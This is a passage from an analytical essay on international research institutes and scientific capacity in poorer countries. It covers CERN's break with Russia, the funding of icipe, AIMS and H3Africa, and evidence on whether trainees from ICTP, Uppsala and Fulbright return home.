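CERN had worked with Soviet physicists during the Cold War, and Russia later became an observer and helped build the collider. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council suspended Russia's observer status. That June it said it intended to let its cooperation agreements with Russia expire, and the main one ended on 30 November 2024. Tsesmelis counted 779 users at Russian institutes at the end of 2023, nearly as many as France had, but a year later CERN's count no longer included Russia.

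The break was partial. Russian physicists employed in other countries could carry on. CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental laboratory in Dubna, near Moscow, that Russia largely funds. The institute still had 305 users at the end of 2024.

According to CERN, its Council waived the second half of the 2022 contribution from Ukraine, an associate member, and all of its contributions for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The full members made up the difference.

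There is a fair case for the Council's decision, since Russia had invaded a state that belonged to CERN, and more than two years' notice gave the experiments time to replace Russian staff and equipment. But the physicists had not started the war, and CERN had long presented itself as a place where science crosses political lines. Russia had no vote. The convention lets the Council expel a full member only for failing to meet its obligations, and only if two-thirds of all members agree, while an observer or a country with a cooperation agreement can lose its place when an agreement runs out.

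SESAME has kept members that are hostile to each other, even when Iran and Israel attacked each other directly in 2024. It may be better than CERN at staying neutral partly because of its membership. Nearly all of CERN's members took the same side over Ukraine, while SESAME has no such majority, and Egypt, Jordan, Cyprus and Türkiye all have diplomatic relations with Israel. But SESAME could not receive Iran's money through the banks despite being neutral, because governments outside the laboratory had imposed the sanctions.

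## Can a research institute in Africa be sustained?

SESAME's members own their laboratory, but outsiders paid for much of its equipment. Some African research institutes have had a similar split between ownership and funding for longer. icipe, the insect science centre in Nairobi, had an African founder and has its own laboratories, but foreign donors have supported it for more than fifty years. The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS) runs small teaching centres in several countries with money from governments, foundations and technology companies. Through Human Heredity and Health in Africa (H3Africa), two foreign funders paid for genetics research by teams at existing African universities and institutes from 2012 to 2022, without building a new institute.

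### The garage in Nairobi

Thomas Odhiambo (1931–2003), a Kenyan, worked briefly at an East African tea research institute. *Thomas Risley Odhiambo*, an obituary by Mengech and Hassanali (2003), reports that the institute's former director told him an African could not be an entomologist. He earned a doctorate in insect physiology at Cambridge in 1965 and returned home to teach in Nairobi.

Two years later the journal Science asked Odhiambo to review the state of research in Africa. He wrote that the continent had too few scientists and too little money to spread them thinly, and should concentrate them in a few well-equipped centres, such as one for insect research. Salam, who was just as worried about isolation, had put his institute in Europe. Odhiambo had a good reason to stay in Africa, because tsetse flies, malaria mosquitoes and African crop pests are easier to study in Kenya than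 in Cambridge.

The centre opened in 1970 with a first-year budget of $10,000. icipe's *Our History* describes rented wooden barracks at the University of Nairobi, where the first postdoctoral researcher worked in a garage that flooded when it rained. But Odhiambo had persuaded 21 national academies of science to sponsor the centre. Under the plan described by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, twenty research directors from developed countries would do research there and train Africans. The centre got some of the best supervisors in the field without paying twenty professors' salaries. Two Dutch universities donated the first laboratory, and the United Nations Development Programme made a large grant in 1972.

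Among the institute's supporters, the academies wanted basic science, while the donors pressed for work that farmers could use, according to *Thomas Risley Odhiambo (1931–2003)*, an appreciation of the founder.

Kenya gave icipe international status in 1977, and in 1986 eleven countries signed a charter that made it an intergovernmental organisation. The charter means no single donor can dissolve icipe, but it did not give African governments control. Eight of the 15 members of the governing council come from a group representing the main donors, so donors have a majority, as they do on the CGIAR council.

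### A crisis and a new director

Under Odhiambo, icipe grew to about 450 staff and an annual budget of $8.5 million, according to Greene's *Odhiambo on Science in Africa*. Funding then became harder to get. The Christian Science Monitor's *African Research Threatened by Lack of Funds* reported in February 1994 that donors with budget problems at home were cutting agricultural research in Africa. Odhiambo was by then the outgoing director, and Mengech and Hassanali call his departure "reluctant".

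His successor was Hans Herren, a Swiss entomologist who, while based in Nigeria, had fought a cassava pest by releasing millions of ladybirds and parasitic wasps. The council's chairman suggested in 1994 that he apply. In *Dr Hans R. Herren, former icipe Director General, speaks about his tenure*, Herren recalled knowing that the transition would be difficult. He described only how he reorganised the research and did not mention the finances, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from shrinking grants and how much from the way icipe had spent them.

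Herren grouped the work under human, animal, plant and environmental health, and icipe still uses those headings. They probably helped with fundraising. The Monitor had reported a tension between African researchers, who put food and malaria first, and Western donors, whose interests were often environmental. With the four headings, icipe could offer something to both.

Odhiambo set up a forum to persuade African presidents to pay for science, and once got seven of them to meet. By 2003 one of the seven, Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria, had contributed more than $5 million to the African Academy of Sciences, but the forum had already closed.

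### More money, less freedom

icipe recovered so well that its income rose by three-quarters between 2017 and 2022. The table comes from an external review published by icipe (2023). Total income includes some earnings besides grants.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core grants | $4.2m | $4.5m | $4.3m | $5.0m | $3.6m | $2.5m |
| Project grants | $15.6m | $18.0m | $25.0m | $25.1m | $32.2m | $33.4m |
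| Total income | $22.3m | $25.1m | $31.7m | $32.2m | $37.9m | $39.3m |
| Core share | 19% | 18% | 14% | 15% | 9% | 6% |

In 2013, 25% of icipe's funding was core funding. It had 79 donors by 2020 (Kelemu, 2020, *A brief history of icipe@50*), so it can lose any one of them and carry on, but few of them will pay for anything except projects. ICTP has the opposite problem, since nearly all its money is free of conditions but most of it comes from one government.

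icipe's campus at Mbita, on Lake Victoria, has good laboratories and houses, and it sits among the smallholders, tsetse flies and malarial mosquitoes that the institute studies. But its clinic closed in November 2019, leaving no good medical care nearby. Some scientists with families now live in Nairobi and make short trips to Mbita, while others spend their weekends in Kisumu, which the reviewers put at 180 kilometres away. The campus is working below capacity. A clinic is a fixed cost, and the reviewers thought such costs had become hard to cover because donors had moved away from core funding.

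icipe has tried to charge projects for a share of its overheads, but recovered only 9–11% of their value when it needed 20–30%. Its staff work on contracts of two or three years, and the reviewers expected trouble in replacing several senior scientists who were about to retire. icipe had already raised their retirement age from 65 to 68 to keep them a little longer.

Small amounts of core funding can help an institute attract much larger sums. In 2016 icipe used some to appoint a head and other essential staff for its office in Ethiopia. Three years later the Mastercard Foundation gave about $56 million, icipe's largest grant ever, for a project there that helps young people earn a living from honey and silk. The reviewers credit the earlier appointments with preparing the office for such investments. According to icipe, Swiss core funding also let it start research on insects as food and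 animal feed. That research later won it a share of a large international prize.

Sweden has been the steadiest supporter. Its aid agency gave $55.75 million in core funding between 1970 and 2025, or about a million dollars a year, according to icipe (2025). But Sweden also suddenly cut 58% of its grant for a regional innovation programme that icipe manages, and icipe had to drop or shrink projects. A pledge of $10 million in core funding for the five years to 2027 comes to $2 million a year, which by itself is less than half what icipe received in 2017. Kenya and Ethiopia are also core donors.

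Africans have led icipe for about 37 of its 56 years. Odhiambo's first two successors were Swiss and German, and the next two came from Ethiopia and Burkina Faso. In 2025 icipe had about 551 staff from 24 countries. Most of its scientists are African, but several chairs of its council have been Swedish.

Between 2018 and 2022 icipe published 964 journal articles, 49% more than in the previous five years. Its researchers discovered a microbe that lives in mosquitoes and stops them passing on malaria, though nobody has yet turned it into a working control method. icipe's best-known invention for farmers is push-pull. Farmers plant a legume between rows of maize to drive off moths and suppress Striga, a parasitic weed, and grow grass around the field to lure the moths away. Farmers in 18 countries use the method. In western Kenya, where icipe developed it, the reviewers were surprised to see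 stunted, Striga-infested maize next to healthy push-pull fields. They advised icipe to find out why and to involve county governments more.

icipe's council commissioned the review, so its complaints deserve more weight than its praise, as with ICTP's evaluation.

### Doctorates that belong to the universities

In 1983 icipe started a doctoral programme with African universities. A student registers at a university and spends three or four years on research at icipe. Scientists from both supervise the thesis, and the university awards the degree. Mengech and Hassanali wrote that by 2003 more than 165 students had taken doctorates this way and over 100 had taken master's degrees, through 27 universities. icipe also takes research students of any nationality under a looser scheme. Across all its programmes, it has trained over 1,000 people to master's or doctoral level.

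The arrangement lets a university use laboratories it could not afford and provides icipe with junior researchers. Postgraduates and postdoctoral fellows were lead authors of 47% of icipe's articles between 2018 and 2022.

The regional programme shrank from 48 doctoral students in 2018 to 36 in 2022. Germany's academic exchange service, which has paid for many of the places, lost about half its budget and funded three new scholarships in 2022 instead of the usual five or six. Over the same period the number of master's students more than doubled, to 170. Nearly four in five master's students were Kenyan, compared with 42% of the doctoral students. The programme was meant for the whole continent but is starting to serve mainly Kenya, its host, probably because a Kenyan master's student is much cheaper to support than a doctoral student from Togo.

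### Mathematics in a former hotel

AIMS began with less equipment than icipe needed. Neil Turok, a South African-born cosmologist then at Cambridge, opened it in 2003 in an old seaside hotel at Muizenberg, near Cape Town. Three local universities (Cape Town, Stellenbosch and the Western Cape) founded it with Cambridge, Oxford and Paris-Sud. Graduates from across Africa live there for a year, pay nothing, and work with resident tutors. Lecturers from around the world fly in to teach blocks of a few weeks.

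The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS) has a model that is cheap to copy, since a centre needs a building, tutors and visiting lecturers. AIMS opened centres in Senegal, Ghana, Cameroon and Rwanda between 2011 and 2016. Another, opened in Tanzania in 2014, later closed. Canada's government committed C$20 million to the expansion in 2010, the Mastercard Foundation has also been a large funder, and the host governments have contributed buildings or money. But AIMS has no grant comparable to the one Italy gives the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) each year, so its managers must keep raising funds for several countries at once.

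The AIMS network had more than 1,800 graduates by 2018, according to Pan African Visions. The website of its machine intelligence course, AMMI, later gave totals of over 2,400 graduates from 44 African countries, a third of them women, and 90 researchers. The students are African, and so were the chief executives who led the expansion, but much of the teaching has come from abroad. This is the main weakness of AIMS, because visiting lecturers can give students an excellent year but leave behind fewer research groups than a permanent faculty would.

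### A master's course paid for by Google and Facebook

The African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI) started in Rwanda in September 2018 and has since also run at the AIMS centres in Senegal and Ghana. Moustapha Cissé, who also led Google's AI centre in Accra, founded the programme, according to AIMS Senegal's *African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI)*. Facebook promised $4 million and researchers from its laboratories in New York, California, Montreal and Paris to help teach (*African Masters in Machine Intelligence*, 2018). Google was the other sponsor. Some teachers came from universities, including Marc Deisenroth, who joined AIMS on secondment from Imperial College London (MacKay, *How a Masters programme in machine intelligence is closing an African tech gap*).

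The students spend a year studying machine learning, starting with its mathematical foundations and moving on to subjects such as computer vision, language processing and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Specialists teach courses on their own methods. In 2021, for example, four leading researchers in geometric deep learning, which builds the symmetries of data into neural networks, taught a course on it and put the recordings online.

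The first class had 31 students from 11 countries, and 40% of them were women. AIMS's *The Timely Launch of the African Master's in Machine Intelligence* (2021) reported close to 200 graduates after three years. A press release carried in Brand Spur's *AIMS partners with Google to pursue joint research interests* (2022) reported only "over 100", which may be an old figure. If AIMS spent all of Facebook's $4 million on those 200 people, that would be $20,000 each, not counting Google's share.

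Some graduates went straight into research abroad. By January 2020 Fadel Thior of Senegal, a member of the first class, was an intern at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, with four others from an internship programme for African students. *Vector hosts internship program for African machine learning students* (Gormely, 2020) reports that eighteen months earlier he had never worked with AI algorithms. Others have gone on to doctorates in Europe and North America, or to industry, including Google's laboratory in Accra. The totals from AIMS and Google count people who finished the course, so they don't show how many work in Africa now.

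Unusually, the course's sponsors supplied its money, its teachers and possible employers. The students benefited, because few universities anywhere could have offered them such lecturers. But companies choose subjects that interest them. Google DeepMind's *A new generation of African talent brings cutting-edge AI to scientific challenges* (2024) describes a newer grant of $4.5 million for a master's in AI for science at AIMS South Africa. The grant is generous and useful, covering scholarships, equipment and computing time, but a course that trained people to find faults in these companies' products would be safer with a different funder.

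### H3Africa's head start

Genetics researchers had mostly studied people of European descent, although African populations are the most genetically diverse in the world. When foreign scientists did study Africans, they often took the samples home to analyse and published with little African involvement. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical foundation, designed H3Africa to reverse this. They spent well over $100 million on about fifty projects in some thirty countries, covering conditions such as stroke, kidney disease, diabetes and sleeping sickness. Nearly all the grants went directly to African institutions, where nearly all the project leaders worked.

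The grants also paid for shared services. A network led from the University of Cape Town trained people to analyse genetic data, and repositories in Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda stored the samples.

Other laboratories could still have published before the African leaders did. A large American laboratory can analyse a new dataset in weeks, while a team that has just hired its first data analyst may need a year or more. H3Africa therefore required teams to deposit their data in an international archive but gave them nearly two years before others could publish from it. Others could see the data for part of that time. The NIH normally allowed about six months. A committee with mostly African members decided on outside requests for data and samples, and people who wanted the samples had to give African scientists a real part in the work.

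The delay made other researchers wait for data that might help patients. It was still reasonable, because the programme existed to build up research groups, and a group that never publishes first finds it hard to win its next grant.

H3Africa researchers published hundreds of papers. In a 2020 Nature paper, they analysed the whole genomes of 426 people from 50 ethnolinguistic groups and found more than three million variants that nobody had described before. The programme also helped produce a cheap gene-testing chip designed for African populations.

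The funding ended as planned, because the NIH fund that paid the NIH's share supports programmes for no more than ten years. The data, the chip and many trained people remained. The Cape Town network moved much of its work into another NIH programme, on data science for health in Africa, which began in 2021 with about $75 million. Continuing was harder for the repositories, which had to look for paying users because their freezers need electricity and staff every year, even without a grant.

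H3Africa's main weakness was that African governments had taken over little of the cost by the time it ended. Its successor depends on the same American agency that funded H3Africa. In May 2025, that agency stopped making new awards that pass money to foreign partners through American institutions, until it had a better way to track them.

### Are these centres islands?

Critics object that a well-equipped international centre can have reliable power, good salaries and foreign visitors while the universities around it decay. It may also draw staff and grants away from them, as CGIAR's centres may have done in Africa. According to Murigi, Tom Kariuki, head of the Science for Africa Foundation, complained at the launch of icipe's 2026–2030 strategy that a handful of "usual suspects" receive nearly all research grants.

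There is some evidence for this at icipe. In 2016 the World Bank put $6 million into a centre for edible insects at Jaramogi Oginga Odinga University in western Kenya, not far from Mbita. Its aims were almost the same as those of icipe's programme on insects for food and feed. Seven years later, icipe's reviewers still had to suggest that the two consider working together.

Other evidence points the opposite way. icipe's students are enrolled at universities, 39 of which are African. The share of its journal articles with co-authors from national research systems rose from 34% in 2018 to 42% in 2022. AIMS is more separate because it takes graduates out of their universities for a year, but it still depends on those universities for new graduates.

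H3Africa was the least isolated of the three, since its teams already worked in African institutions, but it was also the only one to close. Working inside a national institution doesn't protect a programme if the institution can't pay for it. *Approaches to developing the capacity of health policy analysis institutes* compares six institutes, including a Ugandan unit that received World Bank support. When this support ended, the Ugandan government increased its own funding, but not by enough to keep the unit working. An institute in Bangladesh had similar difficulties after British aid ended. The three best-supported institutes had started with only $200,000–400,000 a year from donors, so even small sums can be hard to replace.

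icipe has lasted longer because it has its own legal status and can apply to any donor in the world. But this also makes it easier for African governments to leave the bill to others. At the strategy launch the Kenyan legal scholar P. L. O. Lumumba said that while institutes rely on outside donors, "Africa will not control her scientific destiny".

The Regional Scholarship and Innovation Fund, which icipe has managed since 2018, avoids both problems better than the institutes do. It pays for doctorates at 15 African universities in fields that include energy, farming and AI, with up to a year at a partner institution, usually abroad. Many of its students already teach at African universities. By July 2023 it had received $56 million, 47% of it from African governments, which was more than the World Bank and South Korea had given together. Nine governments were contributing about $2 million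 each, so even fairly poor states will pay for research training when the places are in universities and their own citizens can apply.

The fund had awarded 291 scholarships by 2022, but its future was uncertain. Consultants calculated in 2020 that an endowment would require raising a large sum over 20 years, and nobody has managed to create one. icipe's reviewers reported in 2023 that the World Bank grant for running the fund would end in December 2025, with no prospect of an extension.

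## Did the scientists they trained go home?

Salam's case for ICTP depended on physicists keeping posts in their own countries. Researchers usually check whether trainees do so with a tracer study, a survey that finds former trainees and records where they are and what they do. Its main result is a return rate, the share of a stated group of trainees who later work in their home country. Published return rates for scientific training range from about 43% to more than 90%, and much of the difference comes from which trainees each study counts.

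### Two return rates for one institute

Perez and colleagues found that 64% of ICTP's former students with regular jobs were in their home countries. ICTP's *The Students* reports that about 43% of the 862 people who completed the Postgraduate Diploma programme between 1991 and 2018 had returned home.

The 64% excludes everyone who was still studying, and almost 80% of those people were studying abroad. For example, if half of 100 former students had regular jobs and half were still studying, the 64% would represent 32 people, and almost 40 others would be studying abroad.

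| | At home | Abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular job | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Still studying | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Everyone | 42 | 58 | 100 |

Of the 50 people with jobs, 32 (64%) are at home. Among everyone, the share is 42%, close to the Diploma's figure. In the real survey, about 60% of respondents seem to have had jobs, which would put the overall share at about 46%. Either share could change a lot later. If none of the 40 students abroad came back, the final figure would be 42%, and if they all did, it would be 82%.

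But continuing study can explain only part of the gap, because the Diploma's early graduates finished any doctorates long ago. If the classes were all about the same size, just over a fifth of the 862 graduates finished the Diploma in 2013 or later and might still have been studying in 2018. Even if none of them had returned, the return rate among the older graduates would be only about 55%.

The rest may come from the mix of programmes. The survey covered the classes of 2013 to 2023 in all of ICTP's long programmes except the Associates. It included sandwich students, who stay enrolled at a university at home and so can return much more easily than a Diploma graduate who goes on to a doctorate in Europe. Perez and colleagues did not publish return rates for each programme, but they suggested that ICTP repeat the study with results broken down by programme and country.

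The Diploma figure is also unclear about what people returned to do. ICTP says the 43% who went home teach in colleges and schools or do other jobs. It also says about 43% of graduates have earned doctorates, mostly in the United States and Western Europe. If these are two separate groups, the people who went home generally did not have a doctorate.

The graduates who returned and those who took up doctoral study probably overlap somewhat. In slides about its work, ICTP reports that more than 75% of Diploma graduates have earned a doctorate or are working towards one. If that was also true of the classes up to 2018, at least 18% of graduates both returned and took up doctoral study. We can't tell how many came home with a doctorate. Salam's plan needed people who would do research and teach the next generation, but a return rate counts a schoolteacher and the head of a research group the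 same.

### The people who did not reply

Perez and colleagues surveyed former ICTP students, but only 40% replied. ICTP had no up-to-date list of former students, so the evaluators also advertised the survey on its website and social media. They thought this had solved the problem, but people who still follow ICTP online may differ from those who have lost touch. For example, a lecturer in Nepal who hopes to visit Trieste again may have more reason to reply than an engineer in California.

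Some other surveys had better results. In 2017 the organisers of ICTP's medical physics master's degree surveyed the first two classes. Of 26 graduates, 22 replied, and 20 of those (91%) had gone home. The other two were taking doctorates in Italy.

Uppsala University's International Science Programme supports research groups at universities in Africa, Asia and Latin America. It traced 404 of the 420 people who earned doctorates in those groups between 2008 and 2017. Staff asked graduates to register online, asked group leaders about the others, and searched the internet for anyone still missing (Andersson 2018, *Tracing ISP Graduates 2014-2017*). For the later graduates, group leaders supplied more than half of the answers.

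At the other extreme is a survey of African alumni of the University of California, Berkeley, and five other universities in Canada, the United States and Costa Rica, described in the Association of Commonwealth Universities' *Do international scholarships lead to 'brain drain'*. The researchers invited nearly 1,400 people and got 294 replies. Half of the respondents had returned to their home country, and another 7% divided their time between Africa and elsewhere.

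The table shows how far each return rate could move if all the missing people were in one place.

| Group | Share found | Reported return rate | If all the missing are abroad | If all the missing are at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICTP long programmes, people with jobs | 40% | 64% | about 25% | about 86% |
| ICTP medical physics, first two classes | 85% | 91% | 77% | 92% |
| Uppsala doctorates, home country only | 96% | 86% | 83% | 87% |
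| Berkeley and partner universities | about 20% | 50% | about 10% | about 90% |

The extremes are unlikely, but they show which numbers are reliable. The medical physics figure is more reliable than ICTP's main one, even though it comes from a tiny group. For the Berkeley group, the changes over time are more interesting than the total. About 65% of the respondents who graduated in the 1970s went straight home, compared with about 40% of those who have graduated since 2010. West Africans were less likely to return than people from eastern and southern Africa.

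### Compared with whom?

Perez and colleagues concluded from the 64% that ICTP is "effectively mitigating brain drain". The figure doesn't show that, whatever the response rate, because we don't know where the same students would be working if they had never gone to Trieste.

ICTP does very well compared with American doctoral programs. *Do Return Requirements Increase International Knowledge Diffusion?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2013) cites an estimate that 62% of foreigners who earned American science and engineering doctorates in 2002 were still in the United States five years later. The rate was 81% for Indians and 92% for Chinese. But ICTP does badly compared with the many physicists in poorer countries who never study abroad, since most of them presumably stay in their home countries.

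A much better comparison would be with people who applied to ICTP and narrowly missed a place. They would be similar to the successful applicants in ambition and ability, so later differences between the two groups would mostly be due to the training. Fry and Furman (2023), in *Migration and Global Network Formation*, made a similar comparison between women from developing countries who won fellowships to study abroad and unsuccessful applicants. They studied contacts rather than return, and found that the women shared more of their international contacts with colleagues at home when the home and host countries both had high gender parity.

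ICTP could do the same to study whether its scientists return home. It accepted about a third of the applications it received between 2013 and 2023. Most were for short visits and workshops, but the long programmes also reject people. Tracing a few hundred rejected applicants would tell us more than another survey of accepted ones.

### Most Uppsala students never left

International Science Programme's *Where are ISP graduates today?* gives a return rate of 94% for the 404 doctoral graduates, which looks far better than ICTP's. But that figure counts anyone working in their home region, such as a Burkinabè mathematician in Senegal. The share working in their home country is 86%. The same page also states that 94% work at universities or research institutes in their home countries, but the programme's own tracer reports don't support this.

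The table adds the numbers from Andersson's report to those from the previous one, *Tracing ISP Graduates 2008-2013* (Andersson and Sundin, 2016). The first row may include one person who trained in Sweden.

| Where they trained | Traced | In home country | Elsewhere in region | Outside region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, or sometimes in a nearby country | 254 | 229 (90%) | 17 (7%) | 8 (3%) |
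| Partly at home, partly abroad (sandwich) | 140 | 116 (83%) | 13 (9%) | 11 (8%) |
| Entirely in Sweden | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| All | 404 | 349 (86%) | 31 (8%) | 24 (6%) |

Most of these people never went abroad to study, so they can't be counted as having returned. The sandwich students are the fair comparison with ICTP, and 83% of them were in their home countries, still well above ICTP's 64%.

### Design or selection?

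Uppsala's staff think the programme's design explains the result, because students who do at least part of their doctorate at home keep their contacts there and work on local problems, which gives them a reason to return. The figures seem consistent with this, since half of the ten students who trained entirely in Sweden were working outside their home region, compared with 5% of the others.

But ten people is a small sample, and Uppsala did not send them to Sweden at random. Andersson explains that students usually did the whole degree abroad because their own department was not allowed to award doctorates, and that some had no job at home. So the students who spent the longest abroad were the ones with the least to return to. All five who stayed abroad were physicists, so a shortage of physics posts at home could also explain why they stayed.

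The sandwich students are more informative because there are more of them. In the earlier period, 13% of them ended up outside their region, compared with 4% of those who trained locally. In the later period, the figure was 3% for both groups. If time abroad itself made people more likely to leave their region, we would expect the gap to last.

Andersson mentions a 1976 study that found only 4% of 263 Uppsala fellows had moved to an industrialised country. According to the International Science Programme's *Who benefits from ISP support?*, most of its doctoral students in the early years studied at Swedish universities. External evaluators in 2011 considered the evidence on what graduates went on to do at home anecdotal. If the 1976 figure is roughly right, though, the programme had little brain drain even before it moved its training to students' own countries, which fits badly with the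 importance of design.

Uppsala's figures are most likely high because its students already belonged to a research group at home, and the programme paid to equip that group. Selection explains part of this, because Uppsala backs groups that can use the money. The programme's design also contributes, but through the laboratory and the job at home rather than where the student does the doctorate. The medical physics course fits this explanation too. About three-quarters of the graduates who replied had been working before they enrolled, and hospitals at home needed them. McConnell's advice to ICGEB, to check that a fellow could continue the research at home, follows the same reasoning.

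We can't separate the two effects with the existing figures. To do so, Uppsala would have to choose at random between equally good groups, or at least track the groups it turned down.

Return rates are also a poor measure of what people do after they return. Charles Opiyo worked nights for the Kenyan police while earning a doctorate in materials science at the University of Nairobi, then went back to the police as a chief inspector. Andersson correctly counts him as working in his home country, but Opiyo hopes to do full-time research on solar energy. Andersson and Sundin found that 60% of the 2008 to 2013 graduates published in a journal indexed by Web of Science, a large citation database, between graduating and 2015.

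Uppsala traced its latest graduates between one and four years after their doctorates, so some may leave their home region later. Others may come back, since about half of those outside the region held temporary research posts.

Uppsala's best evidence is probably the number of doctorates and where the students trained, rather than a return rate. The groups and networks it supports produced 161 doctorates in the six years to 2013 and 259 in the next four, more than twice as many a year. Meanwhile the share of students who spent some or all of their training abroad fell from about 44% to 32%. Andersson infers that the groups had become better able to train people themselves, which is what Salam hoped visits to Trieste would eventually achieve.

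### What a returning scientist does for colleagues

A training programme could be worth its cost even with a modest return rate if the scientists who return also make their colleagues more productive.

*Return on Returns* (Fry and Ganguli, 2023) studies an American programme that has trained African researchers since 1988 to work on AIDS. The US National Institutes of Health gave universities five-year grants of about $500,000 a year to bring people over for master's degrees and doctorates. Trainees had several reasons to go home, including money for restarting their research, visa limits and formal agreements.

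The programme's managers reported in 2002 that over 80% had returned. Fry and Ganguli used a stricter measure and found that 244 (57%) of the 426 Africans who took the long courses up to 2014 went home and kept publishing.

They then looked at 2,519 African scientists who already worked on HIV or related diseases at an institution to which a trainee returned. They compared these scientists' output before and after the trainee's arrival with that of 33,016 similar scientists at institutions without a returnee. Each comparison scientist was at a similar career stage and had published about as much in the previous five years.

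Scientists who gained a returnee as a colleague published more, especially with foreign co-authors. They also won more international grants, and more health policy documents cited their work. Their publications rose by about as much whether or not the returnee was a co-author. Fry and Ganguli infer that returnees introduced their colleagues to scientists in America rather than only writing papers with them.

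This evidence is strong by the standards of the field, but it has a gap. Returnees could have chosen institutions that were already improving, so Fry and Ganguli added a second comparison group of scientists at the same institutions who worked on other subjects. This accounts for general improvement at an institution, but not fully for other causes of improvement in a single subject. For example, an American professor might train a Ugandan scientist and at the same time start an HIV project at that scientist's university. The project would have helped the HIV researchers there even if the trainee had stayed in America.

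Fry and Ganguli estimate that the programme cost about $9,200 for each extra paper by local colleagues, compared with an estimated $1.7 million for an extra paper from an American research grant. The comparison is a misleading measure of efficiency because American applicants who miss one grant can often get another. One more grant therefore changes their output very little, which makes the cost of each extra paper very high. The African figure is still low in absolute terms.

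*Bridging the Gap* (Fry 2023) looked at the same kind of returnee and found that colleagues gained more if they had no previous contact with scientists at the world's top institutions. Fry and Ganguli cite similar results from China, where a scheme to attract scholars home raised their colleagues' international publications at lower-ranked universities but not at the leading ones, which already had the contacts.

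### Should trainees have to return?

Some funders require trainees to go home. Foreign students who come to the United States on Fulbright scholarships, funded mainly by the American government, must spend at least two years in their home country before they can apply for a long-term American work visa. Kahn and MacGarvie used this rule to study whether requiring people to return helps their home countries.

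Kahn and MacGarvie followed 249 Fulbright students who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 1993 and 2005. They matched each with another foreign student who, as far as they could tell, was free to stay in the United States. The two students in each pair came from the same university department and graduated at about the same time. Where possible, they also had the same supervisor and came from the same part of the world. The researchers then counted how often scientists in each student's home country cited that student's papers.

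On average, each paper by a Fulbright student got 113% more citations at home than a comparable paper by a student from the other group. For students from poorer countries, it was about 220% more, or more than three times as many. "Poorer" here covers every country outside the richest quarter, so it includes many middle-income ones. The difference grew with time after the doctorate, which suggests it came from being in the country and not from choosing a local subject in graduate school. There was no consistent effect for students from rich countries.

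The rule probably also hurt the scientists' careers. Kahn and MacGarvie had found in earlier work that people who had to return to poorer countries published less than their matched partners. For the home country, the extra citations outweighed the missing papers.

The main doubt is whether the pairs were really alike, because the Fulbright commissions did not pick students at random. A comment printed with the earlier study, *Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation*, makes this point, and a reviewer on the World Bank's development blog found that study the least convincing of the three papers discussed there. Students who already planned to go home may be more likely to apply for a Fulbright. Kahn and MacGarvie checked whether the Fulbright students had cited more work from home while still in graduate school, and allowing for this barely changed the result. This check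 helps, but it can't rule out differences in motivation.

The sample also had no Fulbright students from India or China. India sends more people to ICTP than any other country, so we should be careful about applying the result to ICTP.

A return rule is therefore reasonable for a poorer country that has places for returning scientists to work, if it allows exceptions. A strict rule would have harmed Salam, for example, who left Pakistan after a violent campaign against his religious community.

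### Money and contact

The evidence so far concerns people who went abroad. Institutes such as ICTP also try to help scientists who are still at home, by giving them money or contact with the rest of their field. Economists have used two historical episodes to measure what happens when scientists suddenly lose that money or contact.

When the Soviet Union collapsed, so did its scientists' salaries and research budgets. The financier George Soros set up a foundation that gave $500 each to more than 28,000 of them. To qualify, a scientist needed three recent papers in leading journals. Ina Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) compared scientists who just met this requirement with those who just missed it. The two groups were nearly identical, except that only the first could get the money.

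She found that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the eligibility cutoff and made them more likely to stay in science. This design is more convincing than a matched comparison because scientists could not go back and write another paper to qualify once the foundation had announced the rule. But those who stayed in science could still have left the country. Soviet scientists also already had training, colleagues and laboratories, so the grants kept an existing community working through a crisis. In a country with ten physicists, grants would have a much smaller community to sustain.

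The other episode began in 1914, when the First World War split scientists into two camps that no longer exchanged journals or met at conferences. Allied scientists kept boycotting their German colleagues after the war. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, compares scientists whose fields had depended on leading research from abroad with those whose fields had depended on leading research from their own side.

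After 1914 the first group published fewer papers in top journals and produced less work that later received Nobel nominations. The decline was about twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. Ideas from their papers also appeared less often in later patents.

This is the best support we have for Salam's central claim, that a scientist who loses contact with the frontier falls behind. These scientists had good laboratories in some of the strongest scientific countries, and they still suffered. A physicist alone in Lahore would presumably suffer more. This evidence does not show that isolation makes people emigrate, which Salam also assumed.

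It is also unclear what kind of contact matters. Kahn and MacGarvie mention another study by Waldinger, of German scientists whose Jewish colleagues the Nazis had dismissed. The remaining scientists' output did not fall, although their departments did worse in the long run. Perhaps losing access to the newest papers harms an individual scientist more than losing colleagues in the same department. Many scientists in poorer countries can now read new papers free online, so some of the isolation Salam described in 1951 no longer exists. Fry and Ganguli's results suggest that personal introductions still matter, at least for winning grants and finding collaborators abroad.

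### Can emigrants help from abroad?

Some economists think worries about brain drain are out of date. In *Brain drain or brain gain?*, a 2025 review in *Science*, Batista, Han and colleagues note that 10–50% of highly skilled people emigrate from many lower-income and smaller countries. They argue that emigration can still leave a country with more skills, because the chance of a good job abroad persuades more people to train, and some of them stay.

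Nursing in the Philippines is the best-known case. When the United States expanded visas for nurses, so many Filipinos enrolled in nursing schools that the country gained about nine licensed nurses for each one who left, according to Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides. That depended on private colleges that could add places quickly. A country with one physics department can't train more doctoral students in the same way, because it needs physicists to teach them.

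Emigrants can also pass on contacts and knowledge. In a survey of immigrant professionals in Silicon Valley that Kahn and MacGarvie cite, over 80% said they shared information about technology with people in their home countries. But another study they cite, which tracked the earlier inventions listed in patents, found that inventors who both lived in India cited each other about six times as often as Indian inventors who lived apart. The researchers thought that emigration had reduced the flow of knowledge overall.

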